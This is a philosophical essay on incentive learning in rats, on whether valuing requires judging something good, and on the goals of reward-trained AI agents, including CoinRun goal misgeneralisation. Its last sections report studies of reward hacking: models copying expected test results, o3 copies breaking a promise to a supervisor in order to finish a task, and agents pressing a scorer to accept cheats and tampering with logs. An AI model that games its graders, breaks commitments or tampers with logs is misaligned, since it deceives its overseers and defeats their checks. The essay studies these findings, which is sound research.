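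In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full. Making them hungry did not detectably increase their pressing unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. Rats that had learned while hungry also went on pressing when full, unless they had already eaten the food while full.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested thirst. For six days, their rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half the rats drank a flavoured carbohydrate solution on the thirsty days, and half drank it on the other days. All the rats then learned to press for the solution while water was freely available. The researchers then made half of each group thirsty, leaving four groups of seven, and tested how much all the rats pressed when pressing no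 longer delivered the solution.

At the end of training, the groups averaged between 4.2 and 6.2 presses a minute. In the test, thirsty rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty pressed more than any other group. Those that had drunk it only when not thirsty pressed no more than rats with plenty of water. When pressing produced the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed much more than the others, with no reliable difference between them. So the solution seems to have been equally rewarding to both groups once they got it, but only the rats that had already drunk it while thirsty had acted as if they expected this.

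The groups had only seven rats each, and the key interaction between present thirst and earlier drinking only just passed the usual statistical threshold. A further experiment makes the result more convincing. Rats drank sucrose and maltodextrin solutions, one while thirsty and the other while not, and then learned a separate action for each. When thirsty rats could choose between the actions, they favoured the one for the solution they had drunk while thirsty. If thirst had simply made them more active, they would have performed both actions more.

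### Actions close to the food

Rats can change some actions without tasting the food again. In several of these experiments, rats had to push a panel to reach the food tray. After an illness or a change in hunger, their panel pushing changed straight away, but their lever pressing changed only after they tasted the food again. Robert Rescorla had found that a single illness could reduce lever pressing and chain pulling without a second taste. But his rats didn't have to push a panel, so pressing and pulling came closer to the food in the sequence of actions.

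Balleine and colleagues tested whether an action's closeness to the food explains the difference. Sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After one session, eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test the next day, without sugar water, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less. In another experiment, every rat was injected immediately, and half then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again made those rats perform the first action less but didn't affect the second action.

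These results, together with those on hunger, form a pattern in moderately trained rats:

| What happened | Has the rat tasted the food since? | Action further from the food | Action next to the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness followed the food | No | No change | Less |
| Illness followed the food | Yes | Less | Less |
| The rat became hungry | No | No change | More |
| The rat became hungry | Yes | More | More |

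Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal directed action*, explain such patterns by two processes. In the first, cues associated with food affect behaviour according to the animal's current bodily state, even if it has never had the food in that state. In the second, the animal combines its knowledge of what an action leads to with a stored value for that result, which it has to learn by experiencing the result in the relevant state.

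*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* contrasts these findings with a case where a new bodily need changed behaviour at once. Rats had learned that when a lever appeared, intensely salty water would be squirted into their mouths, and they kept away from the lever. When experimenters later depleted the salt in the rats' bodies, the rats approached the lever straight away, without having tasted salt while depleted. The lever only signalled the salt, and the rats didn't have to press it, so the result fits Dickinson and Balleine's account of cues.

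### Is hunger a desire?

Butlin argues in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017) that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire, partly because experiments on incentive learning show that drives and desires influence action differently. If hunger were a desire for food, we would expect it to make a rat do more of whatever it has learned will bring food. But hunger does not make a rat press a lever more for a food it has never eaten while hungry. According to Matthen's *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), Butlin concludes that hunger acts more indirectly, by changing what the animal finds rewarding. Hunger makes the food more rewarding to eat, and eating it while hungry raises the value that guides later pressing.

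Matthen thinks that hunger is a desire, because it motivates eating without help from any other state. A hungry dog eats from its bowl without knowing that food will restore its energy or that eating is good for it. Hunger also helps us learn. Someone who is hungry in a strange city and finds something delicious on an obscure street is more likely to go back to that street when next hungry there.

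The experiments are compatible with both Matthen's examples. The dog at its bowl is like a rat at the food tray, where hunger affects behaviour at once. The traveller returning to the street is like a rat pressing the lever for a food it has already eaten while hungry. Butlin's case is different, because the rat has to work at a distance for a food it has never eaten while hungry.

Someone who thinks hunger is a desire could say that this rat wants to eat but hasn't learned that this food will satisfy its hunger. That reply doesn't explain as well what happens when rats go from hungry to full. Rats that learned to press while hungry kept pressing when full until they had eaten the food while full. If hunger were the desire behind the pressing, they should have pressed less when full, whatever they believed about the food. Their pressing wasn't just a habit, because eating the food while full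 reduced it.

Schroeder fits hunger into the reward theory differently. He treats it as a short-lived desire derived from a standing desire to keep the body's energy steady, and he attributes that standing desire to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Matthen objects that the reward would then be the return to a steady state, which comes some time after eating, whereas food itself seems to be the reward. Matthen also thinks hunger belongs to the whole animal and not to a part of its brain.

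Defenders of the reward theory could instead accept Butlin's conclusion and say that the desire is for food, while hunger affects how rewarding food is. But then the original version has trouble explaining the thirsty rats that had never drunk the solution while thirsty. Their reward systems would have responded to the solution as a strong reward, so the theory implies that they already wanted it strongly, yet they didn't press for it. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that these rats had a desire they didn't yet know how to satisfy. Pober's version explains the behaviour more simply, because it implies that the rats didn't want the solution much if they didn't expect much reward from it.

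### Does the rat have to feel the difference?

Dickinson and Balleine have suggested that conscious feeling connects an animal's bodily state to the values it stores. On their account, hunger makes a food taste better, the rat feels the pleasure, and the pleasure raises the food's stored value. If so, lever pressing would depend on a conscious evaluation, while panel pushing would depend on an unconscious one.

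The main doubt is that the experiments show only that the rat has to taste the food, not that it has to feel anything. Signals from the mouth or gut might change the stored value without producing a feeling. Carruthers argues on The Brains Blog that pleasure itself can be unconscious, citing the reward signals that the gut sends to parts of the brain below the cortex in response to sugar and fat. We could also write a program that revises its value for an outcome only when it receives that outcome, and nobody would infer from this alone that the program was conscious. To test whether the rat has to feel anything, experimenters would need to compare conscious with unconscious liking in rats, and there is no agreed way to tell which a rat has.

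### What does the stored value represent?

A moderately trained rat seems to have a value for the food that is separate from its knowledge of what pressing the lever produces. It can revise that value by tasting the food, without touching the lever. The value can also be out of date. A newly hungry rat may do little to get a food that would now be very good for it, even though it knows which lever produces it. A habit can also have bad results, but the rat need not be wrong about how good anything is.

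It is less clear what the rat's value is wrong about. The sugar water in these experiments was harmless, since the lithium chloride caused the illness. Three readings of the stored value all predict that a rat will press less after it tastes the sugar water again and lowers that value, but they differ on whether the rat has corrected a mistake. If the stored value represents adaptive value, as Carruthers' theory suggests, the rat has replaced a correct evaluation with a mistaken one. If it is a forecast of how rewarding the sugar water will be, the rat has corrected a mistake. If it is a command to get sugar water, the rat has only weakened the command, which was neither true nor false.

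Carruthers also holds that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built in, so desires, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect. Incentive learning suggests that a rat's response to the thought of a food can lag behind its response to the food itself. When a newly hungry rat thinks of the food, its brain may still respond as it did when the rat was full.

After an illness, but before tasting the sugar water again, a rat presses the lever, which is further from the food, as if the sugar water were still good. At the panel, which is nearer the food, the rat acts as if the sugar water were bad and is less inclined to push. If both tendencies involve evaluations, the evaluations conflict, and the experiments give no reason to treat either one as the judgement of the whole rat.

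## Must a valuer be able to judge that something is good?

A person in the rat's position, who keeps reaching for a food that now disgusts them, could settle the conflict by judging that the food isn't worth eating and treating the reaching as a bad habit. Several philosophers hold that only something that can make such judgements can value anything. If they are right, the rat's stored value for sugar water doesn't amount to valuing it, however well it guides the rat.

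### What the demanding views require

The *guise of the good* is the thesis that anyone who desires something, or does it intentionally, sees some good in it. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, trace it at least to Plato and note that it was central to medieval accounts of desire.

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes someone who says they want a saucer of mud. We would ask what is good about having one, and Anscombe thinks we can go on asking until we reach a "desirability characterisation", a description that shows what is attractive about the thing. If the person insists that they just want the mud for no further reason, it is hard to understand them as wanting it at all. To meet this condition, a system would have to conceive of what it wants in terms that show what is attractive about it.

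Joseph Raz, in *On the Guise of the Good* (2010), applies the thesis to intentional action but not to every desire. Acting intentionally is acting for what one takes to be a reason, and in his view a reason is a fact that gives the action some value. To act intentionally, a system would therefore have to believe that there is some good in what it is doing. In *Appearances of the Good* (2007), Sergio Tenenbaum compares desires to points of view. A slice of cake may look good from the point of view of taste and bad from the point of view of health, and someone who intends to eat it has judged that eating it is good overall. To intend something, a system would therefore have to reach an overall judgment about how good it is, based on how it looks from several points of view.

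Other philosophers require a judgement that something is good only for *valuing*, which they separate from wanting. In *Free Agency*, Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing in favour of drowning the child, not even a merit that other considerations outweigh. Watson concludes that people's appetites and passions are distinct from their judgements about what is worth doing, and that people act freely when their judgements move them. On this view, a system would need judgements that can oppose its appetites in order to value anything.

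T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that to value something is to take oneself to have reasons for certain attitudes and actions towards it. Someone who values a friendship sees reasons to be loyal, to make time for the friend, and to mind if they drift apart. So a system would have to treat facts as counting in favour of a response, not merely respond to them. Christine Korsgaard asks for more in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can notice an impulse, step back from it, and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. On her view, it gives them a reason only if they can endorse it on reflection, given who they take themselves to be, such as a parent or a citizen. This would require a system to represent its own impulses and hold them back while it decides whether to endorse them.

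### What does judgement add?

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, sets out one argument for the demand before rejecting it. A woman looks at her watch because she wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell her. Her desire and belief explain what moves her, but nothing in their content counts in favour of looking. If she were averse to knowing the time, the same belief would lead her to ignore her watch. But we usually think that when people act for a reason, something they have in mind counts in favour of the action, and that they act because it does.

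Donald Davidson tried to explain how a desire can justify an action by treating desires as evaluative. In his example, a cook adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. The thoughts "sage will improve the taste" and "I improve the taste" don't together support adding sage. But "sage will improve the taste" and "it is desirable to improve the taste" do, so if wanting a better stew amounts to accepting the second thought, the want can justify adding sage. A learner with only a strong tendency to add sage has nothing that could justify adding it in this way.

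Judgement also seems to make it possible to be mistaken about value, not just badly adjusted to circumstances. Graham Oddie, in a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), gives the example of an evil demon who threatens the world with disaster unless you admire him. Admiring him is the best thing you can do, but it misrepresents him, because he isn't admirable. So an attitude can suit the circumstances and still be wrong about value.

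This example requires an attitude that represents value, but the attitude need not apply the concept *good*. A value variable that compares food, water and warmth by their benefit to an animal could also misrepresent value. Judgement adds the ability to recognise this as a mistake. The animal's value for a food falls after a bad experience, but a person can conclude that the food was never worth having.

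Another argument is that only something that can judge what is good can disown a desire. The mother in Watson's example rejects her urge because it conflicts with what she thinks is worth doing. Without such judgements, she would only have a stronger inclination overriding a weaker one, and it would be hard to say which was hers. Lewis's addict, who wants not to want the drug, also disowns a desire, but Watson argued that a second desire has no more authority than the first.

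### Wanting before judging

If desiring something means accepting that it is desirable, a creature needs the concept of desirability before it can want anything. Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have this concept. Adults have to teach them the concept, and he thinks they can do so only by disciplining desires the children already have.

Davidson sometimes more cautiously called the evaluative judgement the natural *expression* of a desire. A child could then have the desire without being able to express it. But Velleman points out that such a desire could also move the cook without the evaluative thought being in the cook's mind. The cook would then grasp nothing that favours adding sage, and the gap Davidson wanted to close would reopen.

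Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who also contribute to *The Nature of Desire*, agree that a dog or an infant can want to play ball without believing that playing ball is good. But they warn against relying too heavily on this argument. If dogs have no concepts, and every attitude towards a proposition requires concepts, the same argument would show that a dog's desire isn't an attitude towards a proposition either. They think the argument still counts against theories of desire as evaluative belief, because children acquire evaluative concepts especially late.

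Watson and Scanlon can accept all this and say that small children want things without yet valuing them. That is less convincing for a two-year-old who searches the house for a lost blanket, refuses a new one and is overjoyed when the old one turns up. She has many of the attitudes that Scanlon would expect of someone who values the blanket, but she lacks the thought that she has reason to have them.

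### Wanting the bad because it is bad

In *Paradise Lost*, the defeated Satan says "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe thought Satan could make this intelligible by saying that goodness is slavish and that he keeps his liberty by choosing evil. Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who still loves liberty and glory and rejects the good only as a means to them. Velleman thinks a truly satanic Satan would want evil while correctly judging it to be bad.

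Velleman explains how this is possible by comparing desire with belief. Someone who believes, assumes or imagines that it is raining treats the rain as a fact. Belief differs from the other two because we regulate our beliefs to fit the truth, so nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", although anyone can assume it for the sake of argument. If we regulated our desires to fit the good, it would be just as impossible to want something *as* bad. People do seem to want things in this way, so Velleman concludes that desire doesn't aim at the good. It aims only at the attainable, since we can't desire things we know to be impossible, though we can wish for them.

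He allows that, in a sense, anyone who desires something treats it as good, because they act in a way that would be appropriate if it were good. But he compares this to treating someone like dirt, which doesn't involve a judgement about soil. Treating something as good in this sense is a fact about the person's attitude, not a thought they have.

Velleman's other main case is about reasons. Someone in despair stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes crockery. They aren't trying to feel better, since that seems as absurd to them as everything else. If smashing crockery seemed good, even just for a person in despair, they would deliberately avoid it. Velleman thinks the worthlessness of the act is their reason for doing it and not merely the cause, because worthless acts make sense in light of their despair.

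A defender of the guise of the good could say that a person whose act makes sense to them sees something good in it, perhaps its honesty. Velleman would answer that a person can care about doing what makes sense without caring about doing what is good. The dispute then depends largely on whether making sense is itself a kind of value, and more examples of despair seem unlikely to settle that.

Even if Velleman is right, his examples don't show that a creature can value things without being able to judge them. Satan and the smasher of plates make value judgements and act against them. If anything, the examples support Watson's distinction, because both characters want what they don't value.

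### Wanting without any opinion

Döring and Eker argue that we need not value what we want, even when nothing is wrong with us. In one example, you remember an offensive and unfunny joke at the beginning of a long business meeting. You see nothing good about telling it, but you may still want to. In another example, Thomas wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee. He believes that this is the way to get coffee, but he need not have formed an opinion about whether going there is good.

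Their most careful example is Pauline, a devoted filmgoer who strongly wants to see a French director's first film, which critics either love or hate. If it is good, she will be glad she went. If it is bad, she will regret the evening and won't even feel that she has done her duty as a cinephile. She has no idea which it will be, so she suspends judgement about whether seeing it would be good, but she still wants to see it. A supporter of the guise of the good might say that the chance of a masterpiece attracts her, but that chance comes with the risk of a wasted evening, and Pauline hasn't decided whether the gamble is a good one.

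Döring and Eker also return to Quinn's man who turns on radios. They dispute the conclusion, common among philosophers, that he would make sense if he saw something good in it. If he believed that turning on radios was good in itself, he would be no easier to understand, and arguably harder, because his belief would be as odd as his behaviour. They suggest asking for more detail instead. If a mechanical urge drives him from radio to radio and ruins his other plans, he has a compulsion, not a desire. If not, he may simply be pursuing a goal, even if it is an absurd one.

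This separates wanting from valuing. If a person can want something without evaluating it, then evidence that an animal or a machine has desires is not by itself evidence that it recognises value.

### Desires as appearances

An intermediate view is that desire involves an evaluation that isn't a judgement. Oddie holds that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, much as a white rose appears pink through tinted glasses. Someone who knows about the glasses doesn't believe the rose is pink, and someone can likewise want a cigarette without believing that smoking it would be good. Appearances of value can still give us evidence about what is good, as visual appearances give us evidence about colour.

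He contrasts the man in the radio case with a woman who behaves the same way. In his version, the man turns on radios because a demon has put a chip in his brain, and the man sees no difference in value between a radio that is on and one that is off. To the woman, it seems good that a radio is on, and she feels satisfied when she hears it start. Of the two, only she wants radios to be on. Her desire may still be a poor guide to what is good. If the demon gave her this impression too, it is an illusion of goodness, like the optical illusion in which two equal lines look unequal.

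Oddie argues that a cat could have such appearances even if cats, like rats, have no concept of goodness. His example is his own cat, Cloudy, who stares at his bowl and miaows. The bowl looks empty to Cloudy whether or not he has the concept of emptiness, so in general a thing can appear to have a property even to a creature that has no concept of that property.

We still need to explain how anything could appear *good* to Cloudy. One answer is that desires relate to the concept of goodness as colour experiences relate to colour concepts. We can see shades we have no concepts for, and we form our colour concepts from what we see. Similarly, something could appear good to Cloudy without Cloudy having the concept of goodness, because that concept is formed from desires. The other answer is that goodness is part of how a desire presents something, rather than part of what it presents. Sight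 and touch can present the same round shape in different ways. Similarly, perception and desire can both represent the bowl as full, but perception presents this as true and desire presents it as good.

Döring and Eker object that most desires aren't experiences. You want to live a long and healthy life even while you are in dreamless sleep, when nothing seems good or bad to you. Oddie could say that you are still disposed to find a long life good when you think about it. But then a desire would only tend to produce evaluations, and a person could have one for hours without evaluating anything. Döring and Eker also describe an incurable optimist, Pollyanna, whose coming prison sentence seems good to her because she will have time to read, even though she doesn't want to go to prison. This is less of a problem for Oddie, because his claim that every desire is an appearance of value allows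 something to seem good to a person who doesn't desire it.

In his chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, which Lauria and Deonna summarise, Daniel Friedrich says that we can evaluate something by desiring it, without representing it as good. On his view, wanting coffee involves feeling that one *must* have it, and this feeling is itself a kind of evaluation. He also denies that desires can be correct or incorrect. Someone who wants flowers on their grave makes no mistake, even if the flowers will do them no good. Friedrich's view fits infants and animals as well as Oddie's does, but it rules out desires that are wrong about value. The possibility of such mistakes was the main reason for thinking that a valuer must represent value at all.

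### Aiming at the good by function

*Aiming at the Good* offers a different compromise, in which intention aims at the good because that is its function, and no evaluative thought is necessary. It borrows a principle from teleosemantics, that a state can have a standard of success its owner knows nothing about. A heart's function is to pump blood, even in an animal that doesn't know what blood is. Similarly, an intention's function could be to get its owner to do something good. If an animal intended to eat poisoned bait and ate it, it would have done what it intended, but the intention would not have fulfilled its function.

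Similarly, Velleman says that belief aims at truth because mechanisms "designed" to track the truth regulate it, and he counts evolution as a designer. But he sees no sign that anything regulates desire so as to track the good. Experiments on incentive learning offer at least some sign of such regulation in rats, since tasting a food again changes how hard they work for it. This process may track how rewarding the food is or how much it contributes to fitness, neither of which is the same as how good it is. A functional account of intention would have to explain why its standard is goodness and not one of these.

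The proposal does some of what the guise of the good was meant to do. It allows Satan to intend evil as evil, while implying that his intention is defective in some way. It also covers animals, whose mechanisms can have functions even if the animals have no concept of the good. But philosophers also wanted the guise of the good to explain how people act for reasons, and a function can't do that by itself. The cook who adds sage needs to have in mind something that favours adding it, and a fact about how intentions evolved could be true of the cook even if the cook had never thought of it.

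### An agent with a separate process for evaluation

In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock asks what evaluation would have to be like in any sophisticated agent, human or artificial. The agent he describes forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as it believes it to be, plans how to bring the world closer to its liking, and acts on those plans. Its actions change the world, which changes its beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Evaluation takes beliefs as input but is not itself a kind of belief.

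Such an agent can't store a ranking of all the situations it might face. Pollock calculates that if 150 simple features of a situation matter to it, a ranking might need 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. The agent needs only about 300 entries if it stores a number for each feature and adds them up. If it gives ice cream a value of 6 and sunshine a value of 3, it can work out that ice cream in the sunshine is worth 9 without storing that figure. Adding doesn't work for some combinations. For example, ice cream is much less enjoyable straight after a dill pickle. The agent stores a separate value for each of these exceptions.

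Explaining where the numbers come from is harder. Pollock argues that the agent can't work them out from facts about what is objectively good, because nobody has explained how it would learn such facts. An engineer can't build them all in either, because an agent needs the concept of democracy before it can value democracy, and it can acquire that concept only by learning a great deal about the world. Pollock proposes that the numbers come from *situation-liking*, a feeling of how much the agent likes its present situation as a whole. Hunger, pain and tiredness affect this feeling without involving beliefs, but beliefs come to affect it too through conditioning. The stored value of a thing is an estimate of the total liking it will cause over time.

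Pollock describes a woman who longs to travel abroad. When she does, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and she is frightened to be among strangers whose language she doesn't know. She may take years to notice that she never enjoys herself, and until then she will sincerely say that she likes foreign travel. Pollock thinks both her desire to travel and her general liking for it are open to criticism, because neither fits how she feels while travelling. She resembles the rats that kept working for a food until they tasted it in their new condition.

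The feeling can also be corrected. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they chose, without their knowing they were in it. A physicist in the machine might be delighted, falsely believing they had found a unified theory. So Pollock takes the value of a situation to depend on how much the agent would like it if the agent knew the relevant facts.

Pollock's agent can therefore be wrong about value without applying the concept *good* to anything. It can even do something like disowning a desire, since a traveller who knows she will hate a trip can refuse to act on her longing for it. It does need to detect how much it likes its situation. People can't read their liking as a number, but Pollock points out that we can judge one line to be twice as long as another without measuring either, and he thinks we compare likings in a similar way.

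This architecture doesn't provide a way to question the final standard. If an agent with all the facts would greatly enjoy humiliating people, the procedure would give humiliating people a high value. Someone who can reflect as Korsgaard describes could ask whether humiliating people is worth enjoying, and decide that it isn't. Pollock sets the issue aside by defining value, for his purposes, as whatever the agent's assessments measure.

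### Recognising value and answering for it

To test what the demand for judgement is about, we can ask what else a creature that can't judge is unable to do. A toddler spits out sour milk and reaches for fresh. If Oddie is right, the sour milk appeared bad to her and the fresh milk good, and she is wrong about the fresh milk if it is contaminated. Later she bites her brother to get his cup. Adults will stop her, but they won't blame her as they would an older child, because she can't yet justify what she does, listen to an objection, or give up a preference because the objection is a good one.

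She can't answer for her preferences, but that doesn't mean she can't tell good milk from bad. Watson wanted to explain what makes an action free, and Korsgaard wanted to explain where obligations get their authority. The demanding conditions they set for those purposes may not be necessary for recognising value.

Someone can also judge that something is good without recognising its goodness for themselves. Oddie mentions taking the word of a reliable critic. Someone who has never seen a film can sincerely judge that it is good, and can answer for that judgement by giving the critic's reasons and defending them in an argument. But the film hasn't yet struck them as good in the way that the fresh milk struck the toddler.

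Requiring a valuer to be able to judge that something is good is more plausible for some values than for others. Food, warmth and company can seem good to a creature that has never considered whether they are. It is much harder to see how fairness could seem good to such a creature, because recognising that a share is fair seems to involve comparing it with what other people are entitled to. A toddler may recognise that the milk in her brother's cup is good before she can make judgements, but she will need to be able to make them to recognise that leaving the milk for him is good.

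## Which goal does a trained machine have?

If a toddler reaches for her brother's cup of milk, we can find out whether she wants the milk or the cup by pouring the milk into a different cup and seeing which she reaches for. If a machine trained on reward has a goal, that goal might be the reward itself, whatever earned the reward during training, or whatever the machine now steers towards. These usually go together during training, so they are easy to confuse until someone separates them.

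### The coin and the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated them in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The levels varied, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but in training the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

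The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach. The trained agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but seems to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still often collect it by chance. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin moved. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may only be because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

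The network could learn to seek coins. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

The agent was an actor-critic, and its two parts also seemed to favour different things. On 950 test images, the critic forecast much higher reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The designers had rewarded reaching the coin, but the critic forecast reward at the wall and the actor kept going right.

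### What did training select for?

Teleosemantic accounts identify an agent's goal from its training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that a trained network's weights (the strengths of its connections) encode the functions that training selected the network to perform. The paper notes that training adjusts weights to reduce error, whereas mutations in evolution are random, but holds that both processes create "a clear sense of a goal".

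In CoinRun the goal is much less clear. Training preserved behaviour that led to reward, and in every training level the same behaviour led both to the coin and to the right-hand end. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses ideas from teleosemantics to explain how AI systems could have content. It discusses Fodor's complaint, which he also made about the frog, that functions leave content indeterminate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two substantially different objectives may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

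A defender of the selection account can reply that the coin and the wall played different causal roles. The game awarded points for touching the coin, and reaching the wall would have earned nothing if the coin had been missing. Shea's account favours the outcome that directly helps to preserve a habit, which seems to rule out the wall. But it may rule out the coin too, because the reward changed the network directly, while the coin only triggered the reward. Even if the coin is the goal, that goal makes almost no difference to what the agent does.

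The answer is simpler on the other accounts. If the designers' purpose determines the agent's goal, the goal is to get the coin, because that is what they wanted it to do. The agent keeps going right when the coin moves, so going right is the goal if its present dispositions determine it.

| What fixes the goal | The goal | Running past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' purpose | Getting the coin | Failure |
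| What always accompanied reward in training | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| What caused reward in training | Getting the coin, or the reward itself | Failure |
| What the agent now steers towards | Going right | Success |

### A mistake or another goal?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, in which case running past it would be a mistake. But they also say that the agent has learned the objective of moving right, and running past the coin would achieve that objective.

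These descriptions lead to different predictions. If the agent wants coins but fails to recognise them, better vision should help it collect more. If it wants to go right, better vision will only help it dodge enemies on its way past the coin. Langosco and colleagues think misplaced goals may be more dangerous than incompetence because a capable agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

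The agent might instead want the coin and falsely believe that it is at the end of the level. A person with that belief would turn round on seeing the coin, or at least stop pushing at an empty corner. The agent that jumped at the wall did neither. But it may not have had a belief about where the coin was, because Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which choose each move from the current screen without any memory of earlier ones. "Going right" therefore describes the agent's behaviour better than "wanting the coin", although the agent may be too simple to have a goal in any richer sense.

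Even this answer depends on which changes we test. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. On a dispositional account, the agent was pursuing something yellow all along, even when every yellow thing it met was a line, but it is hard to find anything in the agent's history that would make colour matter more than shape on a selection account.

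The CoinRun agent's critic was wrong whichever goal the agent had, because it predicted a high reward at the wall when the reward was no longer there. So part of an agent can be wrong about future reward while the agent as a whole still gets where it is heading.

### Does a system trained on reward seek reward?

Perhaps the goal is reward, and the coin and the wall are only means to it. Textbooks encourage this reading by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a numerical reward signal, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that dangerous goals may arise from reward maximisation. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued against this reading in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, claiming that reward changes a system but need not be something the system seeks. He calls a system a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers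 getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward.

In one of Turner's examples, you eat pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward signal in your brain. The signal strengthens the thoughts that led you to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the signal would have strengthened that too, but reward doesn't guarantee that you have that thought.

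He also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Even if the robot works out that the button causes the reward, training has strengthened its tendency to tidy up, not its interest in the button. If it pressed the button itself, it would learn to press the button and leave the rubbish where it is, so by its present standards it has a reason not to.

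Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. For example, if the rewarded object is the only red thing around, training also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, natural selection favoured inclusive fitness but did not produce creatures whose overriding aim is inclusive fitness.

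This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward seekers by definition, but it does not show that none will arise. Turner was mainly discussing methods that adjust a policy directly, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, would seek it. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. R-Max, which plans for the highest total reward, seems to support gwern's claim.

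*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that even agents that plan ahead are generally not trying to maximise their reward signal. It describes such an agent as having desires and "a little demon" that edits those desires until they match the reward. Suppose the agent learns that candy brings reward, and so comes to desire candy. It later learns that certain signals in its brain predict the same reward. But candy already predicts that reward accurately, so the demon has no error to correct, and the agent won't necessarily come to desire the signals. The part of the system that makes plans is then trying to get candy, even though the system as a whole maximises reward.

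In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about an underlying value, and takes that value to be the target. This fits the way people revise their wants by inference. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, without any new experience of doughnuts.

### Models that follow the grader

In a later essay, Turner withdrew his argument that training could not strengthen thoughts about reward because systems know nothing about reward early in training. Language models have usually read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He thinks what people call reward hacking is nearly always *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as copying the expected test results into its code.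 In an experiment designed to lead Anthropic's Claude towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking more broadly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. On their definition, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that aims to satisfy the grader will usually behave like one that aims to do what its developers want. The researchers separated these aims by changing the model's beliefs, much as Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from the wall.

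Researchers trained two copies of a language model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while the developer's leaders prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training and came from different stages of its reinforcement learning. For an earlier version, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

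Other evidence supports the same conclusion. OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how tasks were rewarded or graded. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents spent days trying to get the scorer of a hacking test to accept cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

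These findings are strong evidence that some models pursue the approval of whatever scores them, but they do not show that reward is those models' final goal. Turner's definition requires a model to choose between reward and its task. In the promise experiment, the model that broke its word also completed its task, so it never faced that choice. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to serve some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

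Their method fits Stalnaker's account of desire, which ties what an agent wants to how it acts on its beliefs. The two copies start with the same dispositions, so if new beliefs about the grader change how they act, the change reveals what they were disposed to pursue. The method does not need an account of what training selected for, but it assumes the model has beliefs that the documents can change.

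### Agent or device?

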